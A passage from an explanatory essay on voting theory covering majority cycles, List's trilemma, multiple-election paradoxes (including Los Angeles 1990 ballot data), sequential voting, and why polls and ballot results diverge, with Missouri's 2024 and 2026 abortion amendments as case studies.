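List shows that, for all but the simplest decisions, a procedure can have at most two of these. In the court case, majorities accept *p*, *q* and "not (*p* and *q*)". Under basic majoritarianism, the court can't accept the opposite of any of these, and because its judgments must be complete, it can't leave any of them undecided. It therefore has to accept all three, which can't all be true. The budget cycle works the same way if we treat "Large State is better than Deficit" and the other two comparisons as propositions. The trilemma doesn't arise for a single yes-or-no question, or for several questions with no logical connection between them.

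A majority can avoid inconsistency if people's disagreements follow a pattern. Suppose we could line voters up from left to right so that, on every proposition, those who accept it stand on one side and those who reject it on the other. If the number of voters is odd, the person in the middle always agrees with the majority. Her judgments are consistent, so the majority's are too. List cites evidence that discussion in groups of a few hundred people can, under certain conditions, produce the kind of agreement that prevents inconsistent majorities. Researchers don't yet know how far this extends to larger groups.

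Otherwise, the group can overrule a majority. The court does this if it votes on the two conditions and finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. The Borda score did it in the earlier example with five voters, where it ranked Large State above Small State although three of the five preferred Small State.

The group could also leave some questions unanswered. If it accepts a proposition only when more than two thirds of its members do, it can't end up with three propositions that contradict one another, because at least one member would have to accept all three. But in both the court case and the budget cycle, each majority is exactly two thirds, so the group would accept nothing. The court could still vote on the verdict alone, without taking a view on the reasons for it, but a government has to have some budget.

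List applied the trilemma to Prime Minister Theresa May's claim that Brexit was "the will of the British people". She assumed that the people's will was whatever the majority wanted. If majorities can be inconsistent when every voter is consistent, there may be no such will, even if we know exactly what each voter thinks.

### How often majorities cycle

For a long time, theorists expected cycles to be common. If every ranking of three options were equally likely, a large electorate would have a cycle about 9 per cent of the time, and the chance would rise with the number of options. Real elections were harder to study, because researchers rarely had voters' full rankings. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reported a cycle in a poll about who Danish voters wanted as prime minister, and noted that nobody had yet found one in a large electorate.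 In 2014, van Deemen surveyed 37 studies covering 265 elections, which had found 25 cycles, or 9.4 per cent. This figure may be too high, since researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle than one without. Van Deemen concluded that it was still an open question how common cycles are.

Newer and larger datasets suggest that cycles are much rarer than this in political elections. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which respondents rated each party or candidate on an 11-point scale. They turned each respondent's ratings into a ranking. Rankings made this way are always transitive, so any cycle must come from combining the rankings rather than from an inconsistent person.

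They found no cycles across 212 parliamentary elections and one cycle across 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the survey to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Some elections had a clear winner but a cycle among the lower-ranked parties or candidates, so they also checked every possible group of three. Only 5 of 8,099 groups had a cycle.

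In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) used ballots on which the voters themselves had ranked the candidates, and counted how often one candidate beat every other in one-to-one comparisons. When no candidate does, the cause is usually a cycle, but in a small poll it may be a tie.

| Data | Number | With no candidate or option that beats every other |
|---|---|---|
| National election surveys (Barbaro and Kurella) | 253 | 1 (0.4%) |
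| US ranked-choice elections (Todd and Volić) | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections (Todd and Volić) | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian elections (Todd and Volić) | 328 | 0 |
| Internet polls (Todd and Volić) | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

One of the two American cases was a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis with about 10,000 voters. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the people who ranked Worlobah above Arab had reversed that order, Arab would have beaten everyone. The other case was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, where the smallest of the three margins was 46 votes.

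The internet polls had far fewer voters, typically a few dozen, and often many options. Andrew Myers, who runs the service that hosted them, analysed an earlier set and found cycles in 17 per cent of the polls with at least ten votes, but in only 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300.

How often one option beats every other depends on the subject as well as the size. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers many kinds of rankings, including the results of sports competitions. Overall, 86 per cent of the sets of rankings had an option that beat every other, but only 37 per cent of those about cities did. In another 8 per cent overall, and 28 per cent of those about cities, the leading option tied with a rival but lost to none.

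Cycles seem to be rare in political elections because voters' rankings are far from random. Barbaro and Kurella found that people strongly prefer parties close to their own position on a left–right scale, so they seldom rank a centrist party last. This can prevent a cycle even when the results are very close. In a 2017 survey of 938 Dutch voters, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. A few more voters who preferred GroenLinks to the VVD, and the VVD to D66, would have reversed both results and created a cycle. But only 50 respondents had that ranking, so another sample would be very unlikely to contain enough of them.

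These results are about parties and candidates, but majorities might cycle more often over packages of policies. In theory, cycles are much harder to avoid when people disagree along several dimensions, such as taxes, immigration and the environment. Barbaro and Kurella found that in about half of the elections, it took three dimensions to describe how people rated the parties, and there were still almost no cycles. However, the surveys asked about at most nine parties or candidates, far fewer than the possible packages on a long ballot.

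## What happens when packages are voted on one issue at a time

Voters seldom get to compare whole packages. When a ballot has several measures, each voter says yes or no to each one, and officials count the votes on each measure separately. The combined results may form a package that nobody voted for.

Suppose three people vote on three propositions. One votes YYN (yes on the first two, no on the third), another YNY, and the third NYY. Each proposition passes by two votes to one, so the result is YYY, although nobody voted for that package. In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) gave that name to cases where the winning package gets the fewest votes, or ties for the fewest.

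With four propositions, the winning package can be the opposite of the most popular one. Suppose YYYN, YYNY, YNYY and NYYY get two votes each, and NNNN gets three. Each proposition passes by six votes to five, so YYYY wins even though nobody chose that package.

With only two propositions, the winning combination can't be the one the fewest people voted for, but it can come third out of four. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed President Clinton's budget and, three months later, the NAFTA trade agreement. Only 18 per cent of members voted for both, while 36 per cent voted only for NAFTA and 32 per cent only for the budget.

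Majority cycles are a special case of this paradox. In the budget cycle, we can treat "Large State is better than Deficit", "Deficit is better than Small State" and "Small State is better than Large State" as three propositions. The Services group then votes YYN, the Balance group YNY and the Taxes group NYY. All three propositions pass, although nobody with a transitive ranking could vote for all of them. On an ordinary ballot, though, it may be possible to carry out YYY, so it's less obvious that anything has gone wrong.

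### How issue-by-issue voting scores packages

Counting each proposition separately is equivalent to holding a contest between all the packages. Each ballot gives a package one point for every proposition on which they agree, and takes one away for every proposition on which they differ. This is how the three ballots score the eight packages:

| Package | From YYN | From YNY | From NYY | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
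| YYY | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| YYN | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| YNY | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| NYY | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| YNN | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| NYN | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| NNY | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| NNN | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The two methods always pick the same winner. If a proposition has more yes votes than no votes, the difference raises the score of every package with a yes on that proposition and lowers the score of every package with a no. The package with the highest score therefore matches the majority on every proposition.

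Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker compare this to the Borda score, which also awards points in equal steps but bases them on rankings that voters supply. Here the points imply a ranking the voter never gave, in which a package is worse the more it differs from her ballot. Suppose the voter in the prisons example votes for both longer sentences and new prisons. Her ballot gives 2 points to Both, 0 to Prisons Only and Sentences Only, and −2 to Neither, even though Neither is her second choice and Sentences Only is her last.

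Brams and his colleagues also split a package's score into direct and indirect support. For YYY, with each package standing for the number of ballots cast for it, these are:

- Direct support: 3 × (YYY − NNN)
- Indirect support: (YYN − NNY) + (YNY − NYN) + (NYY − YNN)

In the three-voter example, YYY has no direct support and an indirect support of 3. One person voting YYY would have contributed as much as the three voters did together. Direct support is called "coherent" and indirect support "incoherent", but these terms have nothing to do with whether any voter's preferences are coherent.

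### The Los Angeles ballots of November 1990

Researchers need individual ballots to find out how often voters choose the winning package, and these are hard to get. Brams and colleagues had the ballots of about 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County who voted on California's 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. None of these voters was on the winning side of all 28.

With 268 million possible packages, this isn't surprising. Even if every voter had chosen a different package, more than 99 per cent of the packages would have had no votes. The most common choices were abstaining on everything (1.75 per cent) and voting no on everything (1.72 per cent). Only 0.29 per cent of voters followed all the recommendations of the *Los Angeles Times*.

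Three environmental bond measures make a better test, because they produce only eight packages. One was mainly about protecting forests, another would have paid for water projects, and the third would have paid for parks and recreation. In Los Angeles County, the forest and parks measures passed and the water measure narrowly failed, so the winning package was YNY. The last three columns of the table give scores in thousands under three ways of counting the same ballots.

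| Forests, water, parks | Share of ballots | Issue by issue | Approval aggregation | Split aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YYY | 25.8% | 132 | 549 | 474 |
| NNN | 25.3% | −132 | 487 | 446 |
| YNN | 7.8% | 27 | 206 | 153 |
| NYY | 7.7% | −27 | 197 | 152 |
| YNY | 5.9% | 187 | 202 | 135 |
| NYN | 3.8% | −187 | 121 | 83 |
| NNY | 3.3% | 27 | 116 | 75 |
| YYN | 3.0% | −27 | 127 | 73 |

The other 18 per cent of voters abstained on at least one measure. Brams and colleagues' two alternative methods count their ballots differently. Under approval aggregation, a voter gives a full vote to every package her ballot doesn't contradict, so someone who votes yes on forests and parks but abstains on water gives one vote to YYY and one to YNY. Under split aggregation, she gives half a vote to each.

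Both methods select YYY and rank NNN second. One ranks YNY fourth and the other fifth. Abstentions contributed little to this result, since more than four times as many people voted for YYY as for YNY.

Approval aggregation can also produce odd results. Suppose that on two propositions, three people vote YY, two vote no on the first and abstain on the second, and two abstain on the first and vote no on the second. NN then beats YY by four votes to three, with all four coming from people who abstained on one proposition, although nobody voted no on both. Brams and his colleagues prefer split aggregation for this reason. They accept that people might vote differently if they knew the counting method would change, but they doubt that this would have saved YNY.

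YNY won the issue-by-issue count because the two biggest groups, YYY and NNN, almost cancelled each other out. YYY had only 7,891 more ballots than NNN, so the smaller groups decided the result. The water measure failed by 27,188 votes out of about 1.7 million ballots.

The paper describes YNY's support as incoherent, but its own formula doesn't show this. Among people who voted on all three measures, YNY had direct support of about 105,000 and indirect support of about 14,000. The formula subtracts the ballots for the opposite package, so YNY did well because even fewer people voted for NYN. The stronger evidence against YNY is that so few people chose it.

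### What the ballots leave out

Even that evidence is limited, because a ballot shows a voter's choice on each measure but not how she ranks the packages she didn't choose. A package that few people voted for could still be many people's second choice.

In the three-voter example, suppose each voter has separable preferences and cares least about the proposition she opposes. YYY is then everybody's second choice, and seems a good compromise. But the voters could cast the same ballots if the propositions were spending projects and they all thought the town could afford any two of them but would go bankrupt paying for all three. YYY could then be everybody's last choice. *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Lang and Xia, 2016) discusses an example of this kind.

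If everyone in Los Angeles had separable preferences on the three measures, a majority would have preferred YNY to YYY, because these packages differ only on water. When preferences are separable, issue-by-issue voting elects the package that beats every other in one-to-one comparisons, if one exists. So the case for YYY depends on many voters having had non-separable preferences. Some may have thought the programme was worth having only as a whole. But Brams and his colleagues suspect that most people who voted YYY or NNN would have preferred a mixed result to the opposite of what they chose, so YNY may have been tolerable to them.

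Separable preferences don't guarantee a good result either. A majority can prefer the package that reverses every winning decision, which *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) calls Anscombe's paradox. In the earlier table for Ostrogorski's paradox, for example, Party Y's position wins on all three issues, but 60 per cent of voters each disagree with Party Y on two of them.

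Voting issue by issue can even produce a package that every voter likes less than another package. Lang and Xia give an example with three voters, each of whom cares more about one issue than about the other two combined.

| Voter | Ballot | Cares most about |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | YYY | the third issue |
| Ben | YNN | the second issue |
| Carla | NYN | the first issue |

The result is YYN, and each voter has lost on the issue they care about most. All three prefer NNY, under which each would win on that issue and lose on the other two. This happens because yes-or-no ballots don't show how much each issue matters to a voter, and it happens even though no voter's preference on one issue depends on the outcome of another.

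### Voting on whole packages

An obvious remedy is to put the packages themselves on the ballot, have voters rank them, and choose the winner by Borda score. The voter in the prisons example could then show that Neither is their second choice. This works for two or three propositions, but Brams and his colleagues think ranking more than eight packages is probably too demanding.

Naming only a favourite package would be easier for each voter. But if 100 people vote on ten propositions, there are 1,024 possible packages, and it may well be that none gets more than one vote. Even with only eight packages, the winner might have little support. In Los Angeles, YYY would have won with about a quarter of the vote.

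Approval voting lies between these two. Each voter ticks every package she finds acceptable, and the package with the most ticks wins. Under approval aggregation, officials instead infer which packages she supports from her answers on each proposition. Someone who wants all three environmental measures or none can tick YYY and NNN. Someone who wants one bond issue but not two can tick both packages with a single bond. Brams and his colleagues think this would be practical with more than eight packages, since voters don't have to rank them. But a tick doesn't distinguish a voter's favourite from a package she can barely accept, and the number of packages still doubles with each new proposition.

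One way to limit the number of packages is to group only related propositions. Brams and his colleagues suggest that officials could have divided California's 28 propositions into about ten groups of two or three. Voters would have faced 60 to 90 packages in total, two or three times as many choices as on the actual ballot. However, someone would have to decide which propositions belonged together. If officials offered only a few of the possible packages, they would have even more influence over the result.

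Politicians already have this kind of power when they combine several provisions in one yes-or-no measure, as they have done in Missouri. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) gives the example of three vegetarians, three meat lovers and one person who eats everything ordering a pizza together. They reject a pizza with all the toppings by six to one. If the seller instead asks about the meat and vegetable toppings separately, each set passes by four to three, and they get the pizza they rejected.

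To test how far someone could exploit this, Jones and his colleagues used a 2020 American survey to create 1,000 imaginary committees of 31 people. For each committee, they looked for the worst way to divide 11 political issues into bundles. They always found a division that made the majority lose on most of the issues, usually seven or eight, and in one committee it lost on ten. Finding such a division requires knowing how everyone would vote, and the calculations assume that preferences are separable and that each voter cares equally about every issue. They also found that random bundles do more good than harm on average, so the danger comes mainly from letting an interested party choose the bundles.

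People may also judge a bundle more harshly than its parts. *All or Nothing* describes a survey experiment on real ballot measures from the 2022 US midterm elections, in which people gave more weight to provisions they disliked than to those they liked. This negativity bias was strongest on the most complex and least polarised issue. A bundle could therefore fail even if most voters liked most of it.

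Another option is to let voters state conditional preferences, as in a CP-net, but the winning package still has to be computed. *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule* (2024) shows that this computation is prohibitively hard for one such method, even in restricted cases.

### Voting in sequence

Voters could also decide one issue at a time, hearing each result before voting on the next. Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, use the example of five residents deciding whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court.

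| Residents | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Two | Pool Only, Court Only, Neither, Both |
| Two | Court Only, Pool Only, Neither, Both |
| One | Both, Pool Only, Court Only, Neither |

If they vote on both at once, and everyone votes for the parts of her favourite package, the pool and the court each pass by three votes to two, and four of the five residents get their worst outcome. If they vote on the pool first, it passes by three to two, and they then reject the court by four to one. If they vote on the court first, they get the court and no pool, so the order decides the result, as it did in the budget cycle.

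Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, found that voting on issues in sequence can't elect a package that loses to every other in one-to-one comparisons. By the last vote, everyone knows the earlier results, so they are choosing between complete packages, and the winner must beat at least one other. Lang and Xia point out that this is a weak guarantee when there are many issues, because the winner may still lose to all the rest.

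Honest voting in sequence works best if the issues can be ordered so that each voter's preference on an issue depends only on issues the group has already decided. For example, diners whose preferred wine depends on the main course can choose the main course first. But neither order suits the voter in the prisons example, whose preference on each measure depends on the other.

Voters may also look ahead. Suppose the five residents vote on the court first. The one who wants both facilities knows that the others will reject the pool if the court passes, but that everyone will vote for it if the court fails. She prefers Pool Only to Court Only, so she votes against the court, even though she would like a court whether or not there is a pool. Pool Only now wins in either order.

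Strategic voting helps in this case, but *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* (Xia, Conitzer and Lang, 2011) proves that it can also produce terrible results. The paper assumes that all voters know one another's rankings and reason backwards from the last vote. Each vote then becomes a choice between two complete packages, the one that would follow a yes and the one that would follow a no.

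With ten issues, the winner only has to beat ten of the other 1,023 packages, each by a bare majority. A voter may therefore rank it above as few as five or six packages. In the worst case, nobody ranks the winner higher than seventh from the bottom, and every voter prefers the same 969 packages to it.

Changing the order of the issues doesn't always help. With at least 2,048 voters and ten issues, voters can have rankings for which every order elects the same package, and every voter ranks that package among the bottom 12. Honest voting does better if the order suits everyone. At least one voter then ranks the winner 32nd from the bottom or higher, though there may be no voter who ranks it higher than 64th from the bottom.

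These examples are constructed, so we can't infer from them how often such results occur. Voters in a large referendum are unlikely to know enough about one another to vote this way. Lacy and Niou argue that legislatures are better suited than referendums to voting in sequence and trading votes across issues. But legislators also know more about how their colleagues will vote, which makes it easier for them to vote strategically.

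## Why a poll and a vote on the same question can disagree

Even when a ballot has only one measure, the result can differ greatly from what polls suggested. In November 2016, voters in Maine and Nevada decided whether to require background checks for private gun sales. Jonathan Robinson, interviewed in Matt Grossmann's *When public opinion goes to the ballot box* (2022), had estimated with two colleagues that 86 per cent of Nevadans supported background checks for all gun sales, but the Nevada measure passed with 50.4 per cent.

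National polls implied that about 83 per cent of Maine voters would vote yes on the measure, but 52 per cent voted no. These figures come from NRA-ILA's *New York Times* (2022), in which the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm summarises the newspaper's analysis. The measure's supporters had outspent its opponents by more than five to one, according to NRA-ILA (2019).

A gap like this can have many causes, and most of them are compatible with everyone having coherent preferences. So the gap doesn't show that a third of the people in these states contradicted themselves.

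### How far apart polls and votes usually are

Robinson, Christopher Warshaw and John Sides matched about 200 state ballot measures with estimates of public opinion in the same state. The estimates and the votes had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. Very popular proposals usually did worse at the ballot than in polls, whether they came from the left, like gun control and minimum wage increases, or from the right, like parental consent for abortion. Morris (2021), in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling*, points out that the polls therefore had no overall bias towards liberals or conservatives.

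Part of this shrinkage may be a statistical effect. If the estimates contain errors, the highest ones are more likely to be too high than too low, so the votes on those proposals will tend to be closer than estimated. But the errors would have to be very large to make 50 per cent support look like 86. Support for popular proposals doesn't always shrink, either. The Fulcrum reports that 86 per cent of Maine voters supported a ban on foreign spending in elections, compared with 79 per cent in a national survey.

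A gap can appear even when interviewers ask people about a vote they have just cast. Funk (2013), in *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies?*, compared the results of 184 Swiss federal votes with surveys that asked people two or three weeks later how they had voted. The average gap was 4.7 percentage points. The largest was for a law to help working mothers, which 72 per cent of respondents said they had supported but only 55 per cent of votes favoured. Respondents also overstated their support for proposals that had passed, compared with those that had failed.

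Changes of mind can't explain these gaps, because people were asked how they had already voted. Either some people misreported their votes, or people on one side were more willing to answer. Neither is evidence about whether people's preferences were coherent.

### Who takes part

Polls often cover all adults, while a ballot counts only those who vote. In the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on EU membership, 17.4 million people voted to leave and 16.1 million to remain, while 12.9 million registered voters didn't vote. If 55 per cent of the non-voters preferred to remain, a perfect poll of all registered voters could have found a tie on the day Leave won by 1.3 million votes, without anyone being inconsistent. The register also left out most citizens of other EU countries living in the United Kingdom, although the result affected them too.

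Turnout can't explain much of the gap in Nevada. If 86 per cent of adults supported background checks, at most 14 per cent opposed them. Even if every opponent voted, they would make up 49.6 per cent of voters, the share who voted no, only if turnout was about 28 per cent of adults. Turnout in a presidential election is well above that. Morris adds that American adults are somewhat more liberal than American voters. That could explain why polls overstate support for popular liberal measures, but polls also overstate support for popular conservative ones.

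When a poll and a vote disagree because of turnout, the disagreement is not evidence of incoherent preferences, because the two combine the preferences of different people. David Moore, a pollster, makes a similar point about geography in *National Polls, State Ballots Measure Different 'Public Opinions'* (2022).

### What the question asks

The survey question behind the Nevada estimate was about background checks for all sales, including at gun shows and over the internet. On the ballot, voters decided whether to amend "Chapter 202 of the Nevada Revised Statutes" to prohibit certain transfers unless a licensed dealer first carried out a check. Mellman (2022), in *Polls vs. initiative results*, thinks measures lose a lot of support when they are described in such legal language. He was a pollster for the Nevada campaign, so he had an interest in the result. When his firm tested several legal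 descriptions of one background-check measure, support varied by 25 points.

He gives another example from Washington state, where voters rejected a measure to require labels on genetically modified food. Polls had found that 89 to 95 per cent of people favoured labels, but only 45 to 66 per cent did when the question resembled the ballot.

A gap like this isn't good evidence of incoherence, because people may take the two questions to be about different things, as with "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". The ballot may describe exceptions and penalties that the poll left out. A voter with a clear view about guns may also vote no because she can't follow the ballot's wording.

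### Campaigns and elapsed time

A campaign can also change what people expect a law to do. Opponents of the Nevada measure claimed it would make it a crime to lend a gun to a niece while hunting together. Mellman says that the law exempted such loans but that the claim still changed votes.

In 2020, Illinois voted on an amendment to allow higher income tax rates for richer people. City Journal, a conservative magazine, reports that about two thirds of voters supported it in spring polls and 55 per cent in one autumn poll, but only 45 per cent voted for it. Opponents had warned that the legislature would later raise taxes on everyone else. Each side spent about $60 million, according to the Initiative & Referendum Institute (2020), and analysts thought corruption scandals had made voters reluctant to give legislators more money.

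Someone who wants higher taxes only on the rich can coherently support the amendment in spring and reject it in November if she comes to think that other taxes would follow. Like the voter whose view of longer sentences depended on whether the state would build prisons, she has changed her expectations but not her ranking of packages. Changing her ranking too wouldn't make her incoherent, because coherence concerns the preferences she has at one time.

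### Reluctance to change the law

A poll question often asks whether a policy is a good idea, while a ballot asks whether to change the law. To test whether this matters, Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023), in *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?*, surveyed about 6,000 people on four policies, including background checks. They worded the questions in three ways: as an ordinary poll question, with emphasis that the policy would change the current law, and in ballot language. Mentioning the change tended to lower support, though not for every policy, and it explained only part of the gap between polls and votes. Robinson told Grossmann that the effect came mostly from people who were unsure or only weakly in favour.

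Of these causes, this one comes closest to being evidence of incoherence. A person with a complete, coherent ranking should give the same answer to two questions that describe the same change from the same starting point, provided they understand both. But each person in the experiment heard only one version. Some may also have thought that the law already required background checks, and learned otherwise only from the question.

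A preference for the existing law can be coherent too. If a voter isn't sure what a new law would do, she may prefer to wait, since she can vote for it later but might find it hard to repeal. And if she neither prefers one law to the other nor considers them equally good, she may keep the one she has.

### Voting for some other purpose

A voter choosing between two options can get a better result by voting against the one she prefers only if something else is at stake, such as a later vote. Opponents of the Washington labelling measure ran advertisements suggesting that it didn't go far enough. Someone who ranks a strict law first, a weak law second and no law last could vote against the weak law because she thinks rejecting it would make a strict one more likely. This strategic vote would conceal her preference for the weak law over none.

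Other voters use their ballots to express who they are or which side they're on. This is called expressive voting, and it carries little risk for them because one vote almost never decides a statewide election. Mellman warned his clients in Nevada that more than half the electorate owned guns, were Republicans, or both, and that the measure would be in trouble if the vote became a matter of identity.

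Robinson reports that an analysis of local returns in Maine found that support for the gun measure followed the presidential vote more closely than the congressional vote did. That fits expressive voting, but people may also have used their party's position to judge whether the law was good.

People can answer polls expressively too, and they risk even less by doing so. Funk found some of the largest gaps between polls and votes on subjects such as gender and race, where people may worry about how their answers sound. Strategic and expressive answers are poor evidence of what someone wants the law to be, so a conflict between such answers doesn't show that the person's preferences about the law are incoherent.

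### Sampling error

A poll of 900 people typically has a margin of error of about four points on each percentage, and more on the difference between two percentages. The margin covers chance differences in who is sampled, but not the tendency of some kinds of people to avoid pollsters. In *What 2020's Election Poll Errors Tell Us*, the Pew Research Center tested how much such avoidance might matter by reweighting its surveys to contain more Trump voters. Answers about policy changed by less than one point on average, because people who vote for the same candidate often disagree about policy. So these errors can easily reverse a close result, but they can't explain a gap of 36 points, and they don't show whether anyone's preferences are coherent.

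### Missouri in 2024

Missouri banned nearly all abortions in 2022, with no exception for rape or incest. In November 2024, 51.6 per cent of voters approved Amendment 3, a change to the state constitution that protected abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb. On the same day, about 59 per cent voted for Donald Trump, and Republicans who opposed abortion rights won the statewide offices.

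Some people must have voted for both abortion rights and Trump. KFF's *The Role Health Care Issues Played in the 2024 Election* (2024) used a large survey of voters and found that about a third of those who supported the Missouri amendment also voted for Trump. That is about one Missouri voter in six. In Montana, according to PRRI's *Making Sense of 2024’s Abortion Ballot Initiatives*, 58 per cent supported abortion rights and 58 per cent supported Trump, so at least 16 per cent supported both if everybody voted on both questions.

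These voters needn't have been inconsistent. Candidates take positions on many issues, and KFF found that few of these voters considered abortion the most important one. The amendment also made it easier for them to vote Republican, since it seemed to remove abortion from the legislature's control. KPBS's *They split the ticket* (2024) quotes a Republican strategist who thought that some had trusted Trump not to support a national ban and had elected him to deal with the cost of living. If they wanted both a Republican government and legal abortion, their votes matched their preferences. But those who thought the amendment had settled the matter were wrong, because in May 2025 the Republican legislature voted to put abortion back on the ballot.

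Opinion on abortion itself also appears contradictory. Saint Louis University's SLU/YouGov Poll (2026) found in February 2026 that 59 per cent of likely voters thought abortion should be legal in the first 8 weeks of pregnancy, 47 per cent in the first 12, and only 35 per cent in the first 15. These views had hardly changed since 2022. Yet in 2024 a majority voted to protect abortion until viability, which is usually after more than 20 weeks. The ballot offered only that or the existing ban, so voters who would have drawn the line at 8 or 12 weeks had to choose the option they disliked less.

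### Missouri in 2026

The legislature's new measure, also called Amendment 3, would have repealed the 2024 amendment and banned abortion except in emergencies, for fetal anomalies, and in the first 12 weeks for rape and incest. It would also have banned gender transition procedures for minors. Scott Fitzpatrick, the Republican state auditor, said before the vote that abortion was closer to a "50/50 issue" in Missouri, while transgender care for minors was "probably more like an 80/20 issue". Many advertisements for the measure didn't mention abortion, according to KJZZ's *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban* (2026).

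The February poll showed respondents the full ballot text, and 47 per cent supported the measure while 40 per cent opposed it. In September, Rogers and Warren (2026) published revised figures of 50 and 39 per cent in *Top Line Results for February 2026 SLU/YouGov Poll*. The revision increased the lead from 7 points to 11 without any new interviews.

By August the lead had gone, with 43 per cent in favour and 44 per cent against, according to Rogers and Warren (2026) in *Top Line Results for August 2026 SLU/YouGov Poll*. The pollsters had interviewed 305 people in both months, and Spoerre (2026), in *Latest Missouri poll finds another razor thin margin ahead of November vote*, reports that people had switched sides in both directions, at rates of 17 and 14 per cent. The final poll, two weeks before the election, showed a tie, according to Mother Jones' *Missouri defeats an abortion ban at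 the ballot box—again* (2026).

The measure then lost by about ten points. KZIM/KSIM's *Midterm Election Results from Nov 3, 2026* (2026) lists 920,640 votes in favour and 1,126,988 against, with 98 per cent of precincts reporting. In a later count, 55.3 per cent of votes were against. Both counts are unofficial, because the state has until 8 December to certify the result.

The table compares August polls with the results for four Missouri measures. Most of the change between August and the vote could have come from undecided people.

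| Measure | Poll: yes | Poll: no | Poll: unsure | Vote: yes | Vote: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment 3, 2024 (protect abortion rights) | 52% | 34% | 14% | 52% | 48% |
| Amendment 3, 2026 (repeal them, limit transgender care) | 43% | 44% | 13% | 45% | 55% |
| Amendment 6, 2026 (protect citizens' initiatives) | 48% | 21% | 32% | 60% | 40% |
| Proposition A, 2026 (approve new congressional map) | 35% | 32% | 33% | 39% | 61% |

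In every case, the no share grew more than the yes share. On abortion, a no vote kept the ban in 2024 and kept abortion rights in 2026. Reluctance to change the law could explain both results, but a late shift towards one side of the debate can't. However, some people who had made up their minds may also have switched, and undecided people don't always vote no. The Maine Wire (2025) reported in October that voters in Maine were almost evenly divided on a law to make it easier to take guns from dangerous people, with 22 per cent undecided. The law passed with about 63 per cent of the vote.

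### What the Missouri vote shows about each part

We can infer almost nothing from the vote count about how popular either part of the measure was, although KJZZ described the defeat as a message of support for transgender rights. Suppose everyone who voted yes liked at least one of the two parts, and everyone who voted no disliked at least one. Then the percentage who liked the abortion part and the percentage who liked the transgender part must add up to between 45 and 145. Support for limits on transgender care could therefore have been anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Fitzpatrick's guesses of 50 and 80 add up to 130, so the result doesn't refute them.

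Even those assumptions may be too strong. Outlook India's *Missouri Amendment 3 Results 2026* (2026) reports that some anti-abortion activists criticised the measure's exceptions as too generous. A few people who wanted to end abortion rights and limit transgender care may have voted no for that reason.

A survey of midterm voters by the research organisation NORC, with questions from KFF, asked about the parts separately. LGB Courage Coalition's *Missouri Voters Protected Abortion, Not Pediatric Gender Medicine* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against gender transition treatment for minors, quotes the results for Missouri: 58 per cent opposed repealing abortion rights, and 62 per cent supported the ban on transition procedures for minors. The most popular answers therefore combine legal abortion with limits on transgender care, a package that wasn't on the ballot.

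According to KFF Health News' *Midterm Voters Split on Abortion and Trans Healthcare Ballot Questions* (2026), 40 per cent of those who voted no wanted this package. These people made up about 22 per cent of all voters, and if a quarter of them had voted yes, the measure would have passed.

Their vote is easy to understand because state law already banned transition surgery for minors permanently, and puberty blockers and hormones until August 2027. Voting no let them keep abortion rights and, for now, the limits on transgender care, whereas voting yes would have meant giving up abortion rights to make those limits more secure. Among all no voters, 59 per cent said abortion mattered more to their vote, and 33 per cent said the two issues mattered equally.

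The February poll seemed to suggest the opposite. Its director, Steven Rogers, found that views on transgender care predicted support for the measure better than views on abortion did. But a good predictor of a vote needn't be the main reason for it. Only 7 per cent of the measure's supporters in that poll favoured hormones or puberty blockers for minors, compared with 45 per cent of its opponents, so someone who favoured them was very likely to oppose the measure but might still have been voting mainly about abortion. The poll was also taken nine months before the vote, and people don't always know or accurately report their own reasons.

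We can't be sure the transgender limits would have passed on their own, either. A 62 per cent majority in a survey often shrinks at the ballot, and the campaign for a separate measure would have been different. In Colorado, a separate measure to ban transition surgery for minors passed with only 51.9 per cent, though Colorado is a more Democratic state. The other measures the press release cites, in Arizona, Nebraska and Washington, were about sport rather than medicine.

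Many Missourians again voted differently on the measure and the candidates. Fitzpatrick won re-election with 50.2 per cent, and tens of thousands of his voters can't have voted for the amendment he supported. Republicans also kept both chambers of the legislature, though they lost their two-thirds majorities.

### Whether to trust the vote or the poll

People who trust votes more point out that a vote has consequences. A poll respondent can approve of an idea without asking what could go wrong, and often hasn't heard the case against it. By election day, voters have usually had months to hear both sides. Robinson suggests that people become less certain when they, rather than legislators, have to make the change. On this view, the 86 per cent in Nevada supported background checks in principle, and the vote measured how many still wanted them after considering a particular law.

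Mellman, by contrast, argues that the campaign and the legal wording make votes unreliable. If people rejected the law because they believed a false claim about lending guns, their votes don't show what they thought of the actual law. Polls can use plain language, include people who don't vote, and ask about each part of a measure separately. Asking separately is how we know that the Missouri result didn't measure opinion on transgender care.

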